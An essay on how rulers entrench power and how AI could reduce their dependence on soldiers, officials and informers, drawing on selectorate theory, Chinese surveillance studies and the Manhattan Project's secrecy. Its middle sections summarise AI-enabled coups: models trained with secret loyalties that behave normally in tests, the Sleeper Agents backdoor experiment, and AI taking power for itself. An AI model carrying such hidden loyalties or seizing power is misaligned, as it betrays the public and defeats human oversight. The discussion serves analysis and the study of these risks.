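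A larger S lets the ruler pay each supporter less, because supporters have more to lose by deserting to a challenger. A deserter might not get a place in the new winning coalition. If the challenger chose supporters at random, the chance would be W/S. With W at 50, that is one in two when S is 100 but one in 200 when S is 10,000. *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular book by two of the theory's authors, turns this into advice for rulers. LessWrong's *Selectorate theory* lists the advice as five rules, which include keeping the coalition small and having many people available to replace its members.

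Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow observe that leaders find it harder to stay in office where they need good policies to keep political support, which is mostly in democracies. A democratic leader may therefore want a smaller winning coalition, the group whose support keeps a leader in power, even if the country would be governed worse. Technology could shrink this coalition if machines did the work that rulers now need soldiers, officials and informers to do.

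The Independent Institute's review of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the main academic book on the theory, finds that the statistical evidence supports the theory, but that the book sometimes seems to fit historical events to the model after the fact. Hanson and Gallagher's *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (2012) examines East Asia, which is a harder test. South Korea and Taiwan grew quickly for decades under authoritarian governments, whereas a simple version of the theory predicts that small coalitions produce favouritism and poor policy. The replacement model may explain part of this, since Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the threat of communism made the elites of both countries more favourable to development.

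### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A ruler in a constitutional state usually needs other people's consent to take new powers, and this is easiest to get in an emergency, when the danger is obvious. The American economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows by a ratchet. It takes new powers during a war or depression and usually gives up only some of them afterwards, so the next crisis begins with a larger government. By the time a crisis has passed, agencies and contractors depend on the new powers, and the courts may have approved them.

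President Biden's 2023 AI reporting order used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the early months of the Korean War. The rules for ending emergencies can also make expanded government powers harder to reverse. A president can declare a national emergency alone, but since 1985 Congress has needed a joint resolution to end one. If the president vetoes that resolution, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

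Under the simplified rule, a ruler whose p has risen through an emergency power loses something by giving up that power. But a power can also survive because nobody bothers to repeal it, so its survival does not prove that anyone wanted to entrench themselves. Governments also surrender some powers, as the United States did when it ended most rationing and price controls soon after the Second World War.

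### Elites that extended the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that fear of revolution led European elites to share power they wanted to keep, by giving the vote to people who would tax them. Britain extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first of these reforms, opposed universal suffrage and told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Rural riots had broken out the year before. Riots in Hyde Park also preceded the 1867 Act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

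The elite could have tried to buy off the protesters, but it could have stopped paying once the danger had passed, whereas a vote was harder to take back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) explains this with a simple model in which each person can earn 10 in the formal economy or 6 in the informal one. An elite that stays in power will tax away all formal earnings, so ordinary people work informally, hide half their income and keep 3.

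In this model, a revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy. If half survives, each person gets 5, which is more than the 3 ordinary people get under elite rule, so they will revolt unless they get the vote. Everyone earns 10 under democracy, so the elite prefers it to a revolution that would leave it with 5. If only a fifth of the economy would survive, ordinary people would get 2 from a revolution, so they would not revolt and the elite would keep power. With four ordinary people for every member of the elite, each member would then receive 22, which is their own 10 plus 3 from each of the four.

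The 2000 paper adds that frequent threats of revolution can make democracy less likely. An elite under constant pressure has to keep paying, so people can believe its promises. This may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, developed a welfare state before it had effective parliamentary government. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the paper in 2018, but the basic argument about promises also holds in the Academy's simpler model.

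Elites may instead have extended the vote because they came to think it was unfair to exclude most people. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this explains why poorer men got the vote, because Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Sweden and Germany became democracies. They accept that changed values mostly explain why women got the vote in Britain, so women's suffrage is a better counterexample than men's to the theory that elites extended the vote out of fear.

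Party competition is another possible explanation. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed the 1867 Act and may have hoped to win the new voters' support. Their defeat at the next election is only weak evidence against this, because politicians often misjudge voters. Stronger evidence is that the Act increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest.

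Events elsewhere also support the view that the threat of revolution can lead to democratic reform. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic downturns and large popular movements.

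Most of this evidence fits the theory that rulers protect their position, since elites shared power when refusing seemed more dangerous. But their concessions depended on the public's ability to threaten them. A technology that let a government suppress a revolt easily would remove much of the pressure to share power.

### The 1956 AT&T decree

The US government's 1956 settlement with AT&T is a different kind of test of the theory, because the state opened up technology from a company its own military relied on. AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, made more than 90 per cent of telecommunications equipment, and its research arm, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The case ended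 with a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, which kept the company whole but made it license 7,820 patents without royalties and barred it from other industries.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with others from the same year and technical field that had been cited as often before the lawsuit. In the first five years, citations to Bell's patents rose 17 per cent relative to this group, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32 per cent among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6 per cent among large, old companies.

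Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. But citations to the two groups of patents had followed similar paths until 1955, when the settlement was already expected, so the decree probably caused much of the difference. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, also credited the lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

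Innovation did not increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was meant to open to competition. Bell's local telephone companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so rivals had few customers even with free access to the patents. The published version of the study (Watzinger and colleagues, 2020) also found a lasting increase only in other industries.

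The Defense Department had lobbied to keep AT&T together. In 1952 it helped the company obtain a freeze in the lawsuit on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed Bell. The fighting stopped in July 1953, but national defence remained an argument for a mild settlement, much as Higgs's ratchet would suggest. The attorney general invited AT&T to offer concessions "with no real injury" to itself, and the final decree resembled the company's proposal. George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture could explain this outcome even if no politician feared losing office.

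The decree shows that a state can spread valuable technology widely and that small companies may gain most when it does. But the new companies did not threaten the officials who made the decision, so the political replacement effect gave those officials little reason to resist. The part of AT&T that the military most wanted to preserve also stayed intact.

### Predictions for democracies

Democratic leaders face strong competition and need many supporters, so the theory expects them to welcome productive technology and seldom block it. But they also have more room than secure rulers to improve their chances of staying in office. Under the simplified rule, a ruler whose p is already 0.99 gains almost nothing from extra security, while a leader who raises p from 0.55 to 0.65 gains 50 if R + V is 500. Term limits reduce this temptation by lowering V, but they may do little if the leader fears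 prosecution after leaving office or wants the same party to stay in power.

These models mostly assume that a ruler can adopt any technology that suits them. In a democracy, the legislature may refuse to pay for it or a court may forbid its use. The theory therefore supports the premise that leaders want to keep power much more than the premise that the usual checks will fail to stop them. It treats the state as one actor, although the Justice Department and the Defense Department wanted different things from AT&T. It also assumes that rulers can estimate how an innovation will affect their survival, which is difficult when the technology is new.

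AI may be both productive and stabilising. With p at 0.95 and R at 130, such a technology would be worth about 504, more than any option in the earlier table. A ruler who cared only about revenue would adopt it, and so would one who cared only about staying in office, so a government's enthusiasm for AI is poor evidence of a wish to entrench its power. Stronger evidence would be officials giving up revenue or useful public services to gain political control, for example by keeping a valuable model away from newspapers and opposition parties while using it themselves.

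## How AI can reduce a ruler's need for other people

To stay in office, a ruler needs other people to carry out orders. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1741 that governments rest on opinion because the governed always outnumber those who govern. In his example, a sultan might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to win over the soldiers he used to do it. In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt wrote that only robot soldiers could change this.

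Earlier technology mostly made each loyal person more effective. One soldier with a machine gun can hold back a crowd, but only if the soldier is willing to fire. AI might eventually do the jobs of soldiers, clerks and informers, which would leave the ruler with fewer people to persuade.

### The people who can refuse

A government depends on soldiers and police to use force, and they can refuse. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. They explain the difference partly by defection, in which a government's own people withdraw their support, as when troops stop obeying orders. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd, unlike those defending themselves against armed rebels, have time to think about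 what will happen to them if they shoot. Changing sides is also safer when the other side does not kill its prisoners. Their 2011 book of the same title links higher participation to shifts in loyalty, including among the armed forces.

Defection can explain only part of the gap between the 53 per cent success rate of nonviolent campaigns and the 26 per cent rate of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns also attract more participants and more foreign sympathy, and people may choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak. Nearly half of the nonviolent campaigns won only some of their demands or none, so a peaceful movement cannot count on the security forces to change sides. Still, the gap would be hard to explain if soldiers' willingness to shoot made no difference.

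The failed Moscow coup of 1991 shows how soldiers' refusal to obey can help defeat a coup. On 19 August, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, declared a state of emergency. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Formally, they commanded almost every armed force in the country. But crowds gathered around the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance, and some tank crews went over to his side. Members of the KGB's Alpha Group, which was supposed to storm the building, later said they had refused. Three civilians died in a clash on the second night, and the defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. The plotters had also planned badly and failed to arrest Yeltsin, so they might have lost even with more obedient soldiers.

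To replace soldiers completely, AI would have to operate weapons and vehicles, control streets for days, and keep its own machines supplied and repaired. No army is close to that, but AI would help a ruler even if it replaced only some of them. If one operator could direct a hundred armed machines, the ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people and could choose them more carefully.

Officials turn a ruler's orders into payments, permits and arrests. In March 1920 the German nationalist Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz occupied Berlin with rebel troops. The army's leaders would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city, so he gave up after four days.

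AI could take over parts of an official's work sooner than a soldier's, because much of what officials do already consists of handling text and data. To replace officials fully, a system would also need legal authority, and banks, courts and local governments would have to accept its instructions. Replacing officials would also remove people who can delay an order they think is illegal, ask for it in writing or tell a newspaper about it.

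Informants tell a government who opposes it. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 full-time staff and about 180,000 unofficial informants, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. Informants seldom refuse openly, but they protect their friends, settle scores and report what their handlers want to hear. To replace them, an AI system would have to collect information from phones and cameras and interpret it. Governments have been able to collect much of this information for years, but they could never pay enough people to listen to every call. Language models can read and summarise transcripts at very little cost, so informants are probably the easiest of these groups to replace.

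Better information does not always save a government. The Stasi knew a great deal about the East German opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. A ruler who replaces informants with AI but still relies on human police can lose power in the same way.

Rulers who depend on taxes have had to bargain with taxpayers. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years but had to recall it in 1640 to raise money for a war against the Scots. Governments with another source of income can avoid such bargains. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and did not find that growing dependence on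 oil made them more authoritarian. AI could have a similar effect to oil if data centres produced most of a country's wealth with few workers. A state could then fund itself from a few companies, or from its own data centres, and would lose little if everyone else went on strike.

Replacing even some of the people a ruler depends on can make full obedience much more likely. Suppose that a seizure of power needs ten units to cooperate, and that each obeys with a probability of 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If machines that always obey replace five of the units, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and if they replace eight, to 81 per cent.

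Soldiers who see others refuse an order find it easier to refuse too. Copies of one AI model would behave even more alike than soldiers do, because they have the same training and would probably all respond to an order in the same way. A model that reliably refused illegal orders could therefore stop the whole plan, but if it obeyed them, none of the copies would dissent. The result would depend much more on the people who train the model and decide what it will refuse.

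### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that once AI is more capable than people at most kinds of work, a very small group or a single person could seize power, even in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one person, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that are personally loyal to the leader. Human soldiers and officials usually owe their loyalty to a constitution or an office, and they know that a court may judge them later. An AI system has such commitments only if someone builds them in. The leader could often make the change openly, for a respectable reason such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign army. Heads of government are best placed to do this because they already have the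 authority to order it.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The leaders of an AI company could train one into a model and then sell the model to the army or the civil service. The model would behave normally in tests and serve that person or group later. If it also helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Secret loyalties threaten governments as well as citizens, because a state might give important work to systems that serve someone else.

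Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden dispositions can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But the researchers used a simple trigger and a narrow task. It would be harder to create a hidden loyalty that led a model to help one person in thousands of unforeseen situations, and auditors would have more chances to notice something odd.

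Exclusive access to AI could give a small group systems far better than anyone else's at cyber operations, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. The group could use them to gain power until nobody could stop it. Access can become exclusive for good reasons. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, for example, it kept a dangerous model from criminals, but also from newspapers and opposition parties.

The three risk factors have different implications for the government's role. An overseer with good access to a company might discover a secret loyalty that the company's own staff had missed or concealed. State ownership would reduce the power of company executives but make exclusive access by one government more likely. Davidson and his co-authors want governments to oversee AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want several parties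 to share access to frontier systems, rather than leaving the executive branch in sole control.

Their argument relies heavily on a forecast. If AI remains unable to do much of a soldier's or official's work, a plotter will need many human helpers. If several companies and countries have similar systems, no one will have exclusive access for long. The argument is strongest if one project gains a large lead and governments automate quickly, before deciding whom their systems should obey.

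A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who use AI to seize power will "have to trust the AI", because they cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI has goals of its own, it can take power for itself. This ought to deter a careful plotter, but ambitious people often underestimate such risks. An attempt to seize power could therefore leave no human in control.

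### How long such a regime could last

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), written before modern language models, economist Bryan Caplan considered how a dictatorship might become permanent. He pointed out that popular revolts did not overthrow Hitler, Stalin or Mao. Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime, while the Soviet and Chinese systems became milder after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. Caplan therefore worried about technology that would solve the succession problem, such as life extension or genetic screening for loyalty.

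He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decline and rose to 25 per cent if only one country remained. These are personal judgements that nobody could test, but they show how much he counted on rival countries to prevent this outcome, since their prosperity can make a dictatorship's own officials lose faith in the regime.

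AI could leave a dictator's successor with a bureaucracy that still follows the dead leader's instructions. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI systems could keep enforcing the same goals for a very long time, because people could copy the systems, check the copies against one another and restore them after damage. Such a bureaucracy would need AI far more reliable than today's, and the successor might retrain it.

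### Gradual disempowerment and the narrow corridor

Coups are planned, but people could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through society without anyone intending the result. It lists the concentration of power among the systemic risks.

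*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and states need human work. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If AI did most of the work, citizens could still vote, but the government would lose much less by neglecting them. Companies and countries would adopt AI anyway, since those that refused would fall behind. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

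Political rights can protect people whose labour the economy does not need. Most pensioners no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies take great care not to offend them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and they rely on police and judges who would resist an attempt to cancel an election. Nobody knows whether voting rights would last if the economy needed almost nobody's labour and AI also did the work of the police.

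Gradual disempowerment also differs somewhat from entrenchment. A minister who accepts every recommendation from an AI system keeps the office but loses much of its power. If this happened throughout a government, the people in charge might become harder to remove while having less influence over what the state did. Kulveit and his co-authors worry that humanity as a whole, including its rulers, could lose influence.

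*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that the state could become either too strong or too weak. It takes its framework from Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), which argues that liberty survives only while the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. The state becomes despotic when society is too weak to restrain it, while a weak state cannot protect people from private violence or the rule of clans and bosses.

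AI could push a country out of this corridor on either side. Officials could use it to watch everyone and enforce every rule, even those a sensible official would overlook. But if powerful systems spread widely, private groups could evade taxes and outmatch the police, and citizens might stop expecting the government to protect them. A tax office that took a month to process a letter might receive a million AI-written appeals in a day. Bullock and his co-authors want governments to adopt AI to keep up, but with technical safeguards and real human oversight.

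The danger of a failing state complicates the entrenchment argument. Society will change even if AI is kept from the government, because companies and criminals will still use it. A weak government may also respond by assuming emergency powers, so state failure can lead to despotism. But officials can always claim that disorder is near, so each warning of state failure needs its own evidence.

### Evidence from surveillance AI

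The best evidence that AI already helps rulers stay in control comes from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues examined whether local authorities bought this technology in response to unrest and whether it reduced later unrest. They used news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, and almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to 7,837 companies that made facial recognition software. One 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

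Comparing places that have more of the technology with places that have less could be misleading. Police probably buy more of it where they expect trouble, so it could appear to cause the unrest it prevents. Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, because thunder or heavy rain can keep people at home but has little to do with their grievances or with police budgets. They had an algorithm select the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest in each place. They also accounted for whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day, because good weather alone does not start a protest.

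They used this to test whether police bought more facial recognition after unrest that the weather had made more likely. They then tested whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where police already owned more of the technology. The table gives the main results, and its first four rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. A standard deviation measures how far values typically fall from their average.

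| What increased | What happened |
|---|---|
| Local unrest | Police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 when estimated from the weather |
| Local unrest | Police purchases of high-resolution cameras rose by 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations, or 0.56 to 0.60 when estimated from the weather |
| Facial recognition that police already had | Protest-friendly weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest |
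| Facial recognition and cameras together | Protest-friendly weather had about half as much effect |
| A firm's first police contract after unrest | The firm produced about 10 more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6 per cent |

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is stronger than the evidence that purchases reduce unrest. Weather is close to random, but the amount of facial recognition that police already owned was not, and places that bought more of it might have differed in other ways that made protest less likely. Beraja and colleagues tested some of these explanations. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies did not have the same effect, so a generally modern local government is an unlikely cause. Neither past unrest nor police hiring explained the result. Still, their basic estimate of the effect on unrest is only just distinguishable from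 chance, though it is somewhat clearer after they adjust for population.

The data also cover only reported unrest, and Chinese censors might hide more protests in places with more surveillance. However, the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which probably attract different amounts of censorship. Fewer protests do not mean people are more content. Beraja and colleagues claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce, not that it is the main reason for China's political stability.

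Firms that won police contracts after unrest then made more software for both commercial customers and the government. One likely reason is that the contracts gave them access to large amounts of government data. These firms were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than firms that won other government contracts in places with similar unrest. The researchers found no sign that other facial recognition companies suffered, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew talent away from other kinds of AI. In this industry at least, a government could strengthen its control without giving up innovation, unlike the tsars who kept out railways.

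Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition technology, and desk officers made up a larger share of the recruits. The technology of 2013 to 2020 apparently replaced some patrols but still needed people to interpret its output. Language models now do the kind of reading and sorting that desk officers do, so AI may next replace the people whom facial recognition made more important.

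Surveillance can also reduce a ruler's need to keep the public satisfied. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. Local governments with the new systems spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its opponents can act against those few people and no longer has to buy off everyone. This fits selectorate theory, which predicts that rulers with fewer people to please will spend less on public goods.

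### Exports and newer systems

Chinese companies sell surveillance technology to other governments, so its effects could spread beyond China. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They did not find this pattern in imports of AI from the United States or of other advanced technology from China. The quality of the buyers' political institutions tended to decline around the time of the purchases.

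This is weaker evidence than the study of Chinese cities, because it does not show that the imports caused the decline. A leader who is already dismantling the courts may buy cameras as part of the same effort. Democracies use the technology too. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, and advanced democracies were more likely to use it than closed autocracies. Many governments buy these systems to manage traffic or investigate crime. A purchase alone is therefore weak evidence of a government's motives, and the rules for using the system matter more.

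Language models can now do some of the work of censors and analysts. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users were apparently developing a tool to monitor Western social media for protests about China and send reports to Chinese authorities. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) describes Chinese authorities using AI in censorship, policing, courts and prisons. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) found that Chinese models refused political questions much more often than the American models tested.

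These sources are good evidence that governments want to use language models for political control and that developers can build censorship into them. They do not measure whether the models prevent protests or help anyone stay in office, whereas the research on facial recognition tried to measure such effects. A model may refuse a question because its developer fears punishment, so the censorship still depends partly on the state's older means of coercion.

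### What could keep rulers dependent on people

AI can also help a ruler's opponents. A legislator with a small staff could use it to read thousands of pages of agency records before a hearing, and a local newspaper could search public contracts for signs of corruption. Earlier communications technology, including social media, helped protesters in many countries. Such help matters most while elections and courts still work, because the opposition can then turn information into votes or lawsuits. It matters less against a government willing to use force, because a chatbot cannot physically protect dissidents.

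Even in a democracy, the executive can often use classified data and restricted models that are closed to legislative committees. AI will strengthen legislatures only if they have money, good systems and a legal right to the information they want to examine.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has traditionally needed. Anthropic compares Claude's refusal to that of a soldier who will not fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse even when the order comes from Anthropic. Such a system could be a better safeguard than a conscript, who might obey because someone has threatened his family.

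However, anyone who holds a model's weights can train it to stop refusing, so this safeguard is weakest where the ruler owns the model. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialised ones that do not fully follow it. An army might have good reasons to want a model that does not question lawful orders, but unlawful orders are seldom identified as such, so the model might follow those too. Training an AI to follow the law also helps only if the ruler cannot easily change the law.

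Rulers will also probably be unable to replace everyone with AI for some time. Even a heavily automated state needs people to run power stations, repair machines and maintain data centres, and it needs chips that few companies can make. A ruler who dismisses 100,000 police officers may come to depend on a few thousand engineers, who could disable much of the government if they went on strike together. But a small group is also easier to watch, and a ruler can afford to pay each member very well. In the Moscow coup, many people who had never met had separate chances to refuse. There would be far fewer such chances with a few thousand engineers, even if each of them could do more damage by walking out.

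## Nuclear technology under state control, from the Manhattan Project to 1974

About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Most of them had no idea what they were making, and people can refuse to help a government only if they know what they are helping with. People who want a similar project for AI point to how quickly the Manhattan Project succeeded, while critics point to its secrecy and the power it left with the president.

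### Army command and secret money

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt urging research into uranium weapons. A small committee made little progress for several years. The Army Corps of Engineers took over in 1942 because the work needed tight security and enormous factories, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who had overseen construction of the Pentagon, took command that September.

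The government owned the main plants, but contractors built and ran them. DuPont made plutonium at Hanford in Washington state, and companies including Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The University of California managed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where Robert Oppenheimer's scientists designed the bombs. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculates that Hanford and Oak Ridge took about 80 per cent of the money and Los Alamos only 4 per cent. Most of the money therefore went into producing plutonium and enriched uranium, which nobody could buy.

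The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944, but many people stayed only briefly. About a fifth of Hanford's construction workers left every month. On his blog, Nuclear Secrecy, Wellerstein uses army personnel records to estimate that half a million people, or one American in 250, had worked on the bomb by August 1945.

Groves used compartmentalisation, letting each person know only what their job required. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, builders and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while senior scientists, who usually knew the purpose of the project, wore white ones. This limited how much a spy could learn from any one worker, but it also meant that workers who didn't know the purpose couldn't object to it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had no serious bomb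 programme. A machine operator at Oak Ridge with the same scruples could not have made that choice, because operators were not told they were helping to build a bomb.

The secrecy worked less well against spies. Security officers opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet agents, including the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the bomb's design to Moscow, so Stalin knew more about the project than almost anyone in Congress.

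Officials deliberately kept Congress from learning much about the project. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, told Roosevelt that defending it before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The first money came from funds the president could spend at his discretion. Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion.

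By 1944 the project needed money from Congress, and congressional leaders hid $800 million for it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight members knew what the money was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with a New York Times reporter who investigated the episode. But in 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote that officials had mentioned the project in general terms in secret sessions with a House subcommittee, and that members had heard a good deal about it from constituents. Members who knew only that a large secret project existed could not judge whether it was worth the money.

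A few members of Congress tried to find out more. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who looked for wasteful military spending, asked repeatedly to visit Oak Ridge and eventually got a tour. Senator Harry Truman stopped asking about the project when the secretary of war assured him it was necessary. He learned what it was only after Roosevelt's death made him president in April 1945, less than four months before he had to decide how to use the bomb.

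The purpose of the project had also changed. Scientists had first proposed the bomb as a deterrent in case Germany built one. By the time Germany surrendered in May 1945, most of those in charge assumed that the United States would use it against Japan. Wellerstein reports that fewer than a dozen people had a say in this policy, and that a group of Chicago scientists who questioned it never got a serious hearing. Although wartime secrecy was a good reason to avoid a public debate, it hardly justified consulting so few people, since Truman could have asked many more cleared scientists and legislators for advice without revealing anything to Japan.

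### Civilian control and the Atomic Energy Act

After the war, the army supported the May-Johnson bill, which would have kept a large military role in atomic energy. Groves and Bush told Congress that only government control could prevent misuse, but many of the project's scientists campaigned against the bill because they distrusted military control and wanted to exchange research freely again. Truman withdrew his support, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill that put civilians in charge. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to its weak security provisions and small military role. Congress added harsh penalties for revealing secrets before passing the bill, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

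The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the army's plants and laboratories in January 1947. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The table lists the commission's main powers and their limits.

| Subject | What the Act provided | Limit on the government |
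|---|---|---|
| Fissionable material, such as plutonium | The Commission owned all of it, whoever had produced it | It had to compensate previous owners |
| Production plants | The Commission owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time | Private bodies could keep smaller research facilities |
| Weapons | Nobody could make them without official authority | The president had to approve production at least once a year |
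| Civilian uses | Companies needed a licence | Congress had 90 days to consider a new use before the Commission could license it |
| Information | "Restricted Data" stayed secret until the Commission released it | The Commission was supposed to encourage scientific exchange where security allowed |
| Inventions | Nobody could patent an invention useful only for weapons or for making fissionable material | The government had to pay for patents it revoked |

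Under the 1946 Act, Restricted Data meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power. Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out without government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. A history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists describes the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information.

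The Act also let the Commission decide whether to release information that might embarrass it. A new joint committee of Congress had the right to know what the Commission was doing, a great improvement on 1944. But its members could not share Restricted Data with voters or most independent experts, so they had to judge much of the programme without outside help.

### The president's authority to use the bomb

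Under Truman, civilians at the Commission held almost the entire stockpile, so a general could not use a bomb without getting one from them. From Eisenhower's presidency on, the armed forces held nearly all the weapons but still needed the president's authority to use them. Eisenhower gave some commanders that authority in advance, in case an attack cut them off from Washington. Civilian control therefore came to depend more on commanders following orders than on who held the weapons.

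According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the Act covers the manufacture and custody of weapons but not their use. Even so, people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's sole authority to order a nuclear attack. That authority began in practice on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when Truman told the army not to drop another atomic bomb without his express permission. Later presidents relied on their constitutional position as commander-in-chief.

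Truman's order restrained his generals, but nobody gained a similar power to restrain the president. No statute requires a president to get the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or a court before using nuclear weapons. During Richard Nixon's last weeks in office in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no clear legal power to do so.

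### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to put atomic energy under international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, endorsed a plan by a panel that included Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the materials and plants needed to make atomic weapons. This would make inspection easier, because any national plant of that kind would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

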